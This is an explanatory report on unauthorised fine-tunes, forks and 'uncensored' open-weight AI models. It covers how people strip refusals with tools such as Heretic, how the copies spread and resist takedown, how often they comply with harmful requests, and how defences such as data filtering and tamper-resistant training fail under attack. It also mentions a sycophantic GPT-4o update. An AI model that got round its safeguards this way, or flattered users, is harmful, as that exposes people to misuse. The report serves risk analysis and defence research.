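# Enforcing restrictions on unauthorised fine-tunes and forks of AI models, and the effects of suppression

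## Modified copies of AI models and what makes them unauthorised

A modified copy of an AI model is a version altered after the original developer finished it, usually by changing some of the numbers that make it up. People modify models to teach them a new language or a trade, to fit them onto a cheaper computer, or to stop them refusing certain requests. Most of these copies are ordinary and permitted, but some break a licence, a website's rules or a law. Developers, hosting sites and governments then try to remove those copies or keep people from running them. Whether they succeed, and what happens to the copies and their users, depends a good deal on the kind of copy and the rule it breaks.

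### From weights to forks

An AI model consists of numbers, called weights, and a small amount of code that does arithmetic with them. A developer sets the weights by training the model, which means running it on enormous amounts of data and adjusting the weights slightly to improve its output. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* compares the weights to the knobs and dials on a machine.

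Some developers keep a model's weights on their own computers and let people send it requests over the internet. Others publish the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever its licence says. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that most open-weight releases come without the training data or training code, and that some, including Meta's Llama models, have licences that restrict how people may use them.

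Suppose a company releases an open-weight model called Plover, with 8 billion weights. Each weight takes 16 bits, or two bytes, so the download is 16 gigabytes. A technician at a Welsh hospital downloads it, hoping to use it to summarise medical notes in Welsh.

She could fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data, in her case a few thousand Welsh notes. This resembles the original training but is far shorter. Any of the 8 billion numbers may change slightly, and she ends up with a second 16-gigabyte file.

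The cheaper route is an adapter, a small file of added weights that changes the model's behaviour when loaded with it. The common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Plover's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. Take one, $W$, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. The technician leaves it alone and trains two thin matrices instead: $B$, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and $A$, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product has the same shape as $W$, so the software can run the model with

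$$W' = W + BA$$

in place of $W$. The thin matrices hold 131,072 numbers between them, 128 times fewer than $W$. If she does this for 128 such matrices, the adapter comes to about 34 megabytes. It is useless without Plover, but somebody who passes on only the adapter has passed on none of the original developer's numbers. She may not even need a large machine to train it: one method that *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes, QLoRA, trains the adapter beside a base model compressed to 4 bits per weight.

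She can also add the adapter to the base weights once and save the result. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) describes the steps for a model with 7 billion weights. The researchers load it at 4 bits, train an adapter at 16 bits, expand the base weights back to 16 bits, add the adapter and save a single ordinary model file with no separate adapter. They put the rounding error at roughly 0.1 to 0.3 per cent each time they do this.

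People call that step merging, and confusingly they use the same word for combining two whole models. Say somebody else has fine-tuned Plover to write computer code. A merge can be as simple as a weighted average of the two sets of weights, number by number:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = (1-\alpha)\,W_{\text{Welsh}} + \alpha\,W_{\text{code}}$$

where $\alpha$ is a fraction that the person merging picks. This takes no further training and runs on consumer hardware, which is why *Model Merging* (2026) describes it as cheaper still than fine-tuning. By that work's estimate, merges made up roughly 30 per cent of the models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. A merged model has two parents and may inherit two licences.

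A repackaged copy is one that somebody has compressed or converted to run on ordinary hardware, intending no other change. For example, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks Plover to about 4 gigabytes (slightly more in practice, since the file also holds scaling factors), which is small enough for a decent laptop to run. Repackaged copies are common. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports a security researcher's scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026, of which 226,310 used GGUF, a file format popular for running models at home.

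Once the technician uploads any of these files for others, it becomes a fork, a separately distributed version that the original developer does not maintain. A fine-tune that stays on the hospital's server is not a fork. Companies also build on other developers' models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* cites Composer 2, a model in the coding tool Cursor that the tool's maker built on a version of the Chinese model Kimi.

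Finally, a stranger downloads the Welsh fork and alters the weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. The result is an uncensored model, a fork whose trained tendency to refuse someone has deliberately removed or weakened. This takes little skill, since a free tool called Heretic can do it with two lines of instructions, sometimes within minutes, according to Michigan Public. Plover's developer may never hear of the technician, and is even less likely to hear of the stranger.

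### Five ways to be unauthorised

A modified copy of an AI model can break one rule and satisfy all the others, so calling it unauthorised without naming the rule it breaks gives readers little information.

A modified copy may break a licence. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang), a Partnership on AI paper that followed a workshop in April 2024, notes that licences for leading open models typically set limits by number of users, age or location. If Plover's licence excludes companies with more than 100 million users, and such a company puts the Welsh fork into its app, the company breaches the licence even though the fork itself is permitted. Licence terms also get lost as people share files. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch users' forum, describes a members-only file-sharing site of the same name whose catalogue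 lists four compressed Qwen models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but the models' Hugging Face pages state that the base model's licence applies.

A modified copy may be unauthorised because the original model leaked or the developer withdrew it. If an employee posts a larger version of Plover that the company never meant to release, nobody who downloads it has a licence. If the company deletes Plover 1.1 and a user uploads it again, the user breaks the licence only if the company could revoke it, and many open licences are irrevocable. At the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of stolen model weights, though they doubted that current security would hold against the most capable attackers.

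Platforms have their own separate rules, which they may apply unevenly. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 it took down a fork of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber" ("abliterated" is the usual term for a model whose refusals someone has removed by editing its weights). Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found others with similar marketing still up a month later. Removing a model's refusals does not by itself break the policy, which depends on what the model is designed to do.

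Some models are illegal because of what they were made to produce. The United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, has a section on child sexual abuse image-generators in England and Wales. In August the official text still marked that section as prospective, meaning not yet in force. Under the section, whether possessing such a model is a crime can depend on who holds it. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* lists defences for the regulator Ofcom and the intelligence agencies, and a power for ministers to let other organisations possess such models for testing.

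The last ground for treating a copy as unauthorised is the origin of the model. In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) quotes the order as extending to third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which seems to include an American company's fine-tune of DeepSeek's weights. One of the department's stated concerns, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*, is that DeepSeek's servers are in China. That concern hardly applies to a copy running on an agency's own machine, but the quoted wording makes no exception for one. The order doesn't apply outside government procurement, and private businesses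 and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). A fork of DeepSeek can therefore comply with its licence and with Hugging Face's rules, and be lawful for a private business to use, but still be banned in federal civilian agencies.

Most forks fall under none of the five. They are repackaged copies, translations, or specialist versions such as Meditron, a Llama model fine-tuned for medicine. Stokel-Walker counts more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored on Hugging Face in July 2026, equivalent to about 0.2 per cent of the repositories in the November scan. An uncensored model does not necessarily breach anything.

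### Making, sharing, running and harmful use

Someone enforcing a rule against the uncensored Plover can target the making, sharing or running of the model, or the harm a person does with it. Different parties can act on each of these. Srikumar and colleagues map a chain that runs from cloud companies and original developers, through those who adapt models, hosting sites and app makers, to users. Their worked example is sexual imagery made without the subject's consent. The developer can screen the training data, the developer or whoever adapts the model can add filters, the hosting site can refuse models tailored to the purpose, and a social network can limit the spread of the pictures.

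Preventing people from making a fork is the hardest of these aims, because it means stopping everyone who tries. If a thousand people try to strip Plover's refusals and one succeeds, that person can share the result, and the other 999 failures no longer matter much. Those who fail at first are also likely to succeed eventually. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic goal is to make removing them burdensome.

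Anyone with Heretic and a laptop can recreate a fork after it is removed, because the original Plover is still legitimately available to download. Removal still has some value. Alan Woodward, a security researcher whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, accepts that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering everyone a ready-made version. That difference has been shrinking as forks become easier to make.

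How far anyone can control who runs a model depends mostly on its size. Plover takes up 4 gigabytes, so people can run it on a home computer without anyone's permission. A model with 2.8 trillion weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits per weight, far too much for a home computer. Most people who wanted to use it would need a hosted service, a company that runs models on its own machines and sells access, and that company can decline to offer a given fork. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, treats size as only a logistical barrier, which disappears once anyone with enough hardware decides to host the model.

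Harmful use is a separate target for enforcement, because fraud is a crime whatever software is used. Police can arrest a fraudster without removing the model, but its developer can give them little help because it cannot see what people ask a copy running on their own machines. Removing every uncensored fork would still leave plenty of harm in place, because people have also used mainstream chatbots with intact guardrails to plan mass violence, as Michigan Public notes. Removal would also deprive security researchers and police trainers of models they use for legitimate work.

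### Why released weights cannot be recalled

A developer that runs the only copy of a model can reverse an update for every user at once. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which outside testers found excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Each download is a complete working model that can run without contacting OpenAI, and OpenAI cannot switch it off or make its owner install a fix.

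Bengio and colleagues call open-weight release irreversible because nobody can roll back all the existing copies once weights are public. They judge that hosting sites can still significantly hinder many casual bad actors by deleting a model, but not motivated ones if someone has stored the model locally or uploaded it elsewhere.

People often keep copies of these models deliberately. The LibreAGI site exists to preserve models that its members think are likely to disappear, and it gives extra credit to anyone who shares a model of which only one copy remains. At the end of November 2026 its catalogue held 33 entries, about 936 gigabytes in all, and 23 of them were models with their refusals removed. The paper *LibreAGI* compared the catalogue's hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents, which change if the file does) with those on Hugging Face, and all 33 entries matched. All 30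 of the source repositories were still online there and open to anyone. If Hugging Face deleted them, other people would still have exact copies. The collection is small, though, and open only to people who apply or are invited, so a casual user might never find it.

### Suppression and its alternatives

In this report, suppression means any attempt to stop people making, sharing or using forks, whether by removal, blocking or punishment. It can be worth attempting even if some copies survive, since fewer people may find the fork or bother to look. But those who still want it can respond in ways that undo some of the gain. Displacement is the movement of suppressed material or users to another place. For example, if Hugging Face deletes the uncensored Plover, its maker may move it to a file-sharing network, or its users may switch to another site. Concealment is disguising what a model is,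 where it came from or who uses it, as when the maker uploads the fork again as "Sandpiper-8B" with no mention of Plover. Counting the models on the original site would not detect either response.

The alternative to suppressing forks is to tolerate them, which means knowingly leaving them available, with or without conditions. A common condition is gating, which requires users to identify themselves or accept terms before they can download a model. In practice, it can be unclear whether a host has left a fork up knowingly. The person who made the GLM-5.3 fork that Hugging Face removed in October has another on the site, also without its refusals but without "offensive cyber" in the name, and users must accept conditions to access the files. Hugging Face may have decided to tolerate the second model, or nobody may have looked at it. Stokel-Walker asked Hugging Face why it had removed one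 fork and not others, but got no answer.

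## How modified models are produced, repackaged and spread

Several people often repackage or share a modified model before it reaches its users. Suppose the stranger who removed Plover's refusals uploads the result to Hugging Face as a 16-gigabyte file. Somebody else, who has never spoken to the stranger, compresses it to 4 gigabytes and uploads the smaller file from their own account. A third person adds that file to the library of Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, under a short name that people can type to install it. A fourth writes a chatbot and puts the code on GitHub, the main site for sharing software. The chatbot fetches the model by its short name, and the people who use it may never have heard of Plover.

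Anyone who wants to suppress the fork could target any of these four people. The effect would depend on how many others do the same job and how easily they could take over. The most detailed count of people doing these jobs is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs. It covers only uncensored models.

### Counting uncensored models

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some Chinese or Japanese, that suggest a model is uncensored, and collected everything published by 15 accounts known for such models. It found 17,727 repositories (a repository is a page holding a model's files) and used GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, to sort them and remove false positives. Removing these, 30 per cent of the total, left 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 held original uncensored models, 8,164 held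 repackaged copies, 547 held merges and 178 held training datasets for uncensored models.

Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, and 10a Labs did not estimate how many models it misjudged or how many the search missed. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) give some idea of the likely error in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, for which they labelled 2,436 models themselves and tested automatic methods on them. Keyword matching classified 74 per cent of the models correctly, and Meta's Llama 3.3 classified 85 per cent correctly from the uploaders' descriptions. GPT-5 is stronger and probably did better, but a classifier that relies on descriptions will miss a fork with an innocent name and description.

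Two other counts used different criteria, so the totals are not comparable. Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face by July 2025, including models never trained to refuse, such as the original Mistral-7B. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories belonging to 1,303 accounts by September 2025, using keywords that included "roleplay". Repackaged copies are the majority in all three counts: 66 per cent for 10a Labs, 75 per cent for Lin and colleagues and at least 54 per cent for Sokhansanj.

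These models are also less popular than the totals might suggest. Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million downloads for all 8,608 repositories together. A single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. (Hugging Face counts downloads and not people, so somebody who fetches the same file ten times may count ten times.)

### Producers

10a Labs found at least 1,055 people who had removed refusals from models, and 61 per cent of them had published only one uncensored model. The 22 most active made 31 per cent of the original uncensored models, so if Hugging Face had closed their accounts, more than two-thirds of the originals would have remained.

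Production has grown since removing refusals became quick and cheap. In the 22 months to October 2025, producers published about 89 originals a month. Over the next four and a half months, after the release of Heretic, a free tool that automates the job, they averaged about 338. About half of Heretic's users stopped after one model, compared with 69 to 75 per cent of people who used fine-tuning. One account produced uncensored versions of models from 72 families in 79 days.

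Heretic appears to explain only part of the rise. 10a Labs traces 54 per cent of the originals from early 2026 to it, leaving roughly 155 a month, still well above the earlier 89. Some of those may also be Heretic models, since 21 per cent of all originals carry no sign of the producer's method. Better labelling could also explain part of the rise, because a keyword search finds a model called "Plover-heretic" more easily than one whose name doesn't show that it has been modified.

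Producers have also changed which models they start from. Chinese models were the basis of 1 per cent of new uncensored repositories in the first quarter of 2024 and 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has stayed near half since. Most of these repositories derive from Alibaba's Qwen models. 10a Labs attributes the shift to Qwen's general popularity, not to a preference among producers for Chinese models. The developer whose licence a new fork might breach is therefore now about as likely to be Chinese as Western.

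### Repackagers

10a Labs' figure of 2.4 copies per original is an average (8,164 copies divided by 3,471 originals), and the copies are very unevenly spread. An account called huihui-ai made 192 originals, which other people repackaged about 1,800 times, an average of more than nine copies each. Without huihui-ai, the overall average falls to about 1.9. Some originals presumably have no copies at all.

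10a Labs concludes that deleting a producer's upload does not meaningfully reduce a model's availability. That seems right for popular models, since copies remain in other people's accounts and often on other sites, but the conclusion is inferred from an average and may not apply to obscure models.

A compressed copy is also a good substitute for the original. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful prompts to 12 compressed models and to the originals they were made from. The originals answered 72 per cent of the prompts without refusing, and the compressed models answered 68 per cent.

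Repackaging is far more concentrated than production, with three accounts making 52 per cent of the copies. The largest, mradermacher, made 2,905 using a partly automated process and a public request page, where users have started about 3,000 discussions. Triangle104, which has since disappeared from Hugging Face, made 936, and RichardErkhov made 364. These three accounts may represent only two groups, because the owner of the RichardErkhov account claims to belong to "Team mradermacher". That account has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, so uncensored models are a small part of its output.

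10a Labs calls repackaging the narrowest point in the chain, where action against a few accounts would affect the most copies. But the fact that a few accounts do most of the work now doesn't mean others would find it hard to take over. A repackager doesn't need to know how to remove refusals, and only 24 per cent of producers currently repackage models as well. Lin and colleagues found that some uploaders had used a conversion service on Hugging Face itself. If mradermacher stopped, the requests could go to somebody else, though fewer models might reach home users in the meantime.

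It is less clear how many people use the copies. Sokhansanj reports that compressed models made up 47.5 per cent of the repositories but only 10.1 per cent of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) gives an even lower share, 4 per cent, for compressed models on Hugging Face as a whole. But the 10.1 per cent is hard to reconcile with Sokhansanj's finding that mradermacher, which is known for compressed copies, alone accounted for 21.5 per cent of all downloads of uncensored models. The 10.1 per cent is probably too low, because Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels without opening the files.

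People who download a repackaged copy of any model, uncensored or not, mostly have to trust the repackager about what is in it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories, from 61 publishers. None recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it and confirm that the file matched its source. A hosting site that suspects "Sandpiper-8B" is a compressed copy of Plover faces the same lack of records. Some copies also work badly. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 compressed and uncompressed models capable of writing code from Ollama's official library and found seven that could solve almost none of the programming tasks.

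### Registries and applications

Copies also spread without any effort from the people who made them, because smaller hosting sites often copy models from Hugging Face to fill out their own catalogues. Lin and colleagues looked for the 11,598 models they studied on five such sites and found a third of them on at least one, mostly on OpenCSG and ModelScope.

The chain ends with applications that build in an uncensored model, use one by default or recommend one. 10a Labs found 1,643 of them on GitHub. Programmers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025.

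The growth in applications sped up in the middle of 2025, too early to be explained by a wider choice of uncensored models. Heretic did not yet exist, and Sokhansanj's data, which run to the end of August 2025, suggest that the growth in uncensored models was slowing at around that time. Uploads to Hugging Face did not peak until early 2026, at between 879 and 1,077 a month.

10a Labs attributes the difference to ease of installation. If a programmer builds a chatbot on the uncensored Plover, the chatbot's users must be able to install the model. If it exists only as a large file on Hugging Face, each user has to find a version that suits their computer and set up software to run it. If it is in Ollama's library, one command does all of this. The library was maturing in mid-2025, just as the number of applications began to grow rapidly. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43 per cent of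 the applications, while 14 per cent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The most widely used family of uncensored models, Dolphin, is in Ollama's library and powers 499 applications, while Huihui-ai's models power 109 despite those 1,800 copies.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Ollama is popular for running models of every kind (Patodiya cites a scan that found 155,423 installations exposed to the public internet), so programmers might have mentioned it whichever model they chose. Dolphin's creator has also published 1,566 repositories, so the family has an advantage in numbers as well as convenience. Something else may also have changed in 2025, such as AI tools making applications easier to write. Still, the surge in models came after the applications, so it cannot have caused them. If 10a Labs is right, removing a model from an easy-to-use library could reduce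 its use even if every copy on Hugging Face stayed up.

The purpose of the applications is harder to establish. 10a Labs classified 411 of them, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classified the other 75 per cent as ambiguous. It reported no harmless category, although 16 per cent of the applications were tools for processing documents. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals spend a week reading 1,045 GitHub repositories, in which they identified 229 applications using uncensored models. They judged 14 of these malicious, about 6 per cent, and thought most of the others benign. The two searches covered different dates and used different terms, but such a large gap suggests that the 25 per cent figure depends heavily on how "malicious" is defined.

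Many of the applications probably have few users. All 1,643 together had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, or seven each.

Businesses get modified models from the same sources. Venice.ai, which sells access to models, commissioned an uncensored model from Dolphin's creator, and hobbyists then repackaged it 73 times. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a newer company that sells access to a modified GLM-5.3. Lin and colleagues traced 52 websites to 98 open models that they classed as uncensored, and found that the licences of 25 of those models prohibited commercial use. One of the sites, the erotic role-play service Muah.AI, had renamed two Dolphin models "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)", which hid their origin from its customers. Anyone could download Dolphin at the time, so the motive was presumably commercial and not a response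 to suppression.

### What uncensored models will answer

The counts depend on what uploaders say about their models. Researchers test how the models behave by giving them harmful requests and recording how often the models comply.

Sokhansanj gave 50 such requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied partly or fully with 80.0 per cent of the requests, and the unmodified ones with 19.2 per cent. These figures are averages for two groups, although people often read them as before and after. Most of the modified models had no unmodified counterpart in the test. Many of the requests were not dangerous in the ordinary sense. Sokhansanj based some on Chinese and European regulations, and one asked for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. The contrast was sharper for plainly harmful requests, such as one for a script to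 defraud elderly people. Compliance with these was almost zero among the unmodified models and more than 75 per cent among the modified ones.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) compares a model before and after its refusals were removed for a legitimate purpose, which was to stop it from refusing criminal case material or toning it down. The proportion of summaries that the model sanitised fell from 12.3 to 3.7 per cent, while its compliance with a standard set of harmful requests rose from 14.5 to 55.5 per cent. Its scores on three tests of general ability changed by at most one point, but its score on a test of truthfulness fell by about seven points.

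Compliance tests can miss other changes of this kind. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), Fafuła compared 21,600 decisions by models from two families, with and without their refusals. The modified models were more optimistic and used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Someone who removes refusals to get franker summaries may also get a model with worse judgement, which a test that only counts refusals would not reveal.

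Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models in a pilot of its counter-terrorism benchmark. Its director, Adam Hadley, describes the pilot in CTC Sentinel, the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. Two of the models were uncensored ones that anyone could download, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57 per cent of responses were outright refusals. In another 15 per cent, the model began by refusing and then supplied the content anyway.

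Unlike Sokhansanj, Hadley's team also tried to measure whether the answers would help an attacker. For each prompt, software ran the equivalent web searches and gathered what a competent person could find in a similar time. The team then graded how much the model's answer added to those findings, which they call uplift. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, they also considered whether the answer was accurate. About a third of all responses gave usable uplift.

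If each model answered about the same number of prompts, the two uncensored models produced some 7 per cent of the responses, so at least three-quarters of the useful answers came from models with their guardrails in place. Presenting a request as research instead of stating a harmful purpose also raised compliance among ordinary models from 17 to 42 per cent. An uncensored model therefore gives an attacker less extra help than a comparison between 100 per cent compliance and none would suggest.

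### From compliance to harm

Hadley describes his results as a lower bound because his team asked each question once, with no follow-up or attempt to trick the model. The pilot also covered only 26 of the 152 types of misuse on the team's list, and all the prompts were in English, according to the accompanying press release, Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). A more persistent questioner would probably get more out of the models. However, the results are a lower bound on what models will answer, not on harm. An answer causes harm only if someone who means to hurt people asks for it, can't get the same help elsewhere, and manages to carry out the plan. The benchmark partly addresses the second condition by comparing answers with web searches, but it doesn't address the other two.

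Researchers disagree about how much to fear terrorists' use of modified models. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, object to the habit of treating violent extremists as quick and skilful adopters of new technology. Hadley cites other sceptics who argue that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to get. He accepts nearly all of their reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion, because an uncensored model on a private computer now meets all three criteria and is beyond any company's control. This is a good argument that terrorists could easily use such models, but it doesn't show whether they do.

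There is little evidence about the actual use of uncensored models. Michigan Public reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched an attack with an "uncensored" AI, but it is unclear whether this is true. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools, but the organisation does not report how many cases, if any, involved an uncensored model.

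## Building open models that resist modification

A developer cannot recall an open model, but it can try to make the model less useful to people who alter it. The two main ways are to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, and to train the finished model so that later harmful fine-tuning works poorly.

Plover's training data included material on dangerous pathogens, and its developer then trained it to decline questions about them. Once the stranger had removed the refusals, the model could answer those questions. If the developer had left that material out, the model would still have answered, but incorrectly. To add the missing knowledge, the stranger would have had to find good material and train the model on it, which is much more work than removing refusals.

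Neither method would stop people from copying, redistributing, compressing or renaming Plover, or from using it in breach of its licence. Each method also protects only the model its developer applies it to. If somebody else releases an equally capable model without such protection, anyone who wants the missing knowledge can use that model instead.

### Filtering the training data

The best-known test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). Few groups outside the large companies can afford to do this, but it let the researchers compare models that differed mainly in their training data.

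The filtering began with a list of key terms, which another language model drew up from 24,453 documents on biology with possible weapons uses. Software searched every training document for these terms and passed the roughly 91 per cent that contained fewer than two. The strict filter discarded the rest. A gentler version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that were probably harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

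The researchers then gave the models questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the test, which did not show them a choice of answers. They showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

To test whether the models would stay ignorant, the researchers fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). The filtered models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one, according to a summary by the lead author, O'Brien (2026).

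The researchers mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, a defence that developers add after training to scramble a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. The two worked about equally well before any tampering, but filtering lasted more than ten times as long under harmful fine-tuning. Circuit breaking also failed quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopedia text, so the Welsh technician could have disabled it by accident. The filtered models still lacked the harmful knowledge after the same fine-tuning.

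A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information if somebody puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer to each, and the filtered models answered them well. Circuit breaking was better than filtering at preventing this, and combining the two gave broader protection, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied text when they were used together.

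Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works when a skill depends on precise facts found in a small part of the data. Writing a letter to defraud elderly people requires no such facts, so filtering would probably do little to prevent it.

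The models in the study were small, had not been trained as chatbots, and were weaker than other open models of their size. Evidence from stronger models is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and they note that developers publish too little about their filters for precise comparisons.

### The cost of restoring what the filter removed

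Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run of 305 million tokens costs about $50 in computing time, and that reversing the 2025 filter costs less than $100. They treat the run as a full reversal, which is a stronger claim than O'Brien's summary makes, so the true cost may be higher, though most individuals could still afford it.

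In their own experiment, they trained models with up to 3 billion weights on protein sequences instead of text, leaving out proteins from viruses. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, costing $47 to $79 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, which is mildly encouraging.

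These prices exclude the cost of obtaining suitable data, which O'Brien and colleagues think could be the main obstacle for attackers. The dataset and tests they borrowed cost more than $200,000 to make, and material on actual weapons would require rarer expertise. But nobody has measured how good the data must be, and the protection weakens once one person shares either a suitable dataset or the fine-tuned model.

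More recent work tries to make modification harder. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents from the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in computing power. Both reductions grew with the size of the model. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after a leading method of unlearning, which means trying to remove knowledge from a finished model.

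In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by training the model against the removed material. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. In a model with about 1 billion weights, undoing this took 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. That is 20 times as much, but still only 0.01 per cent of what the model had originally trained on.

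Those figures are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in the 2025 study, mostly because the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when their model could predict the text of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model could. Some of that improvement may have come from learning the style of journal articles. The 2025 study required correct answers to questions, and its models were larger. A claim that a model "withstands" a given number of tokens therefore means little without a description of the test.

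O'Brien has since become less optimistic about his own results. In 2025 he and his colleagues argued that a model that has to look up dangerous information adds little, because its user could read the same sources. He now thinks this argument relied too heavily on the chatbots of the time. Current models carry out long tasks on their own, so one that lacks this information could still greatly help someone who supplies the right documents. He calls filtering insufficient for open models and worries that companies are treating it as a complete solution.

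### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can instead leave the knowledge in place and make the safeguards harder to remove. In one method, TAR, the training software repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning, measures how harmful the model would become, and adjusts the weights to make such an attack less effective.

Another method, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Fine-tuning relies on a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's error would change if each weight increased slightly. If an attacker takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the error on a harmful task, the error on ordinary tasks changes by roughly

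$$\Delta L_{\text{ordinary}} \approx -\eta \, (g_{\text{harmful}} \cdot g_{\text{ordinary}})$$

where each $g$ is the gradient for that kind of task. SEAM trains the model until the two gradients point in opposing directions. Their product is then negative, the change is positive, and every step towards the harmful task makes the model worse at everything else.

Both ideas are sensible, but such defences have done poorly in independent tests. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but independent testers have never found one that lasted more than several hundred steps.

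*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent evaluation, tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each combination. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general ability, because a model that complies with every request but has lost its abilities is of little use. The study graded answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model, including five with built-in defences, scored at least 0.74 under the most effective attack against it. Early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results.

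Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. None resisted every attack. TAR reduced the average harmfulness score on one model from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two. A version released by TAR's developers did somewhat better, but it scored about 0.18 on the test of general ability, against 0.45 for the undefended model, so few people would choose to download it.

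The defences did better against a weak attack that used at most 64 steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. After careful tuning, one called Booster cut the harmfulness score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. A defence like that might help the technician if a few bad examples slipped into her data, but it wouldn't stop the stranger.

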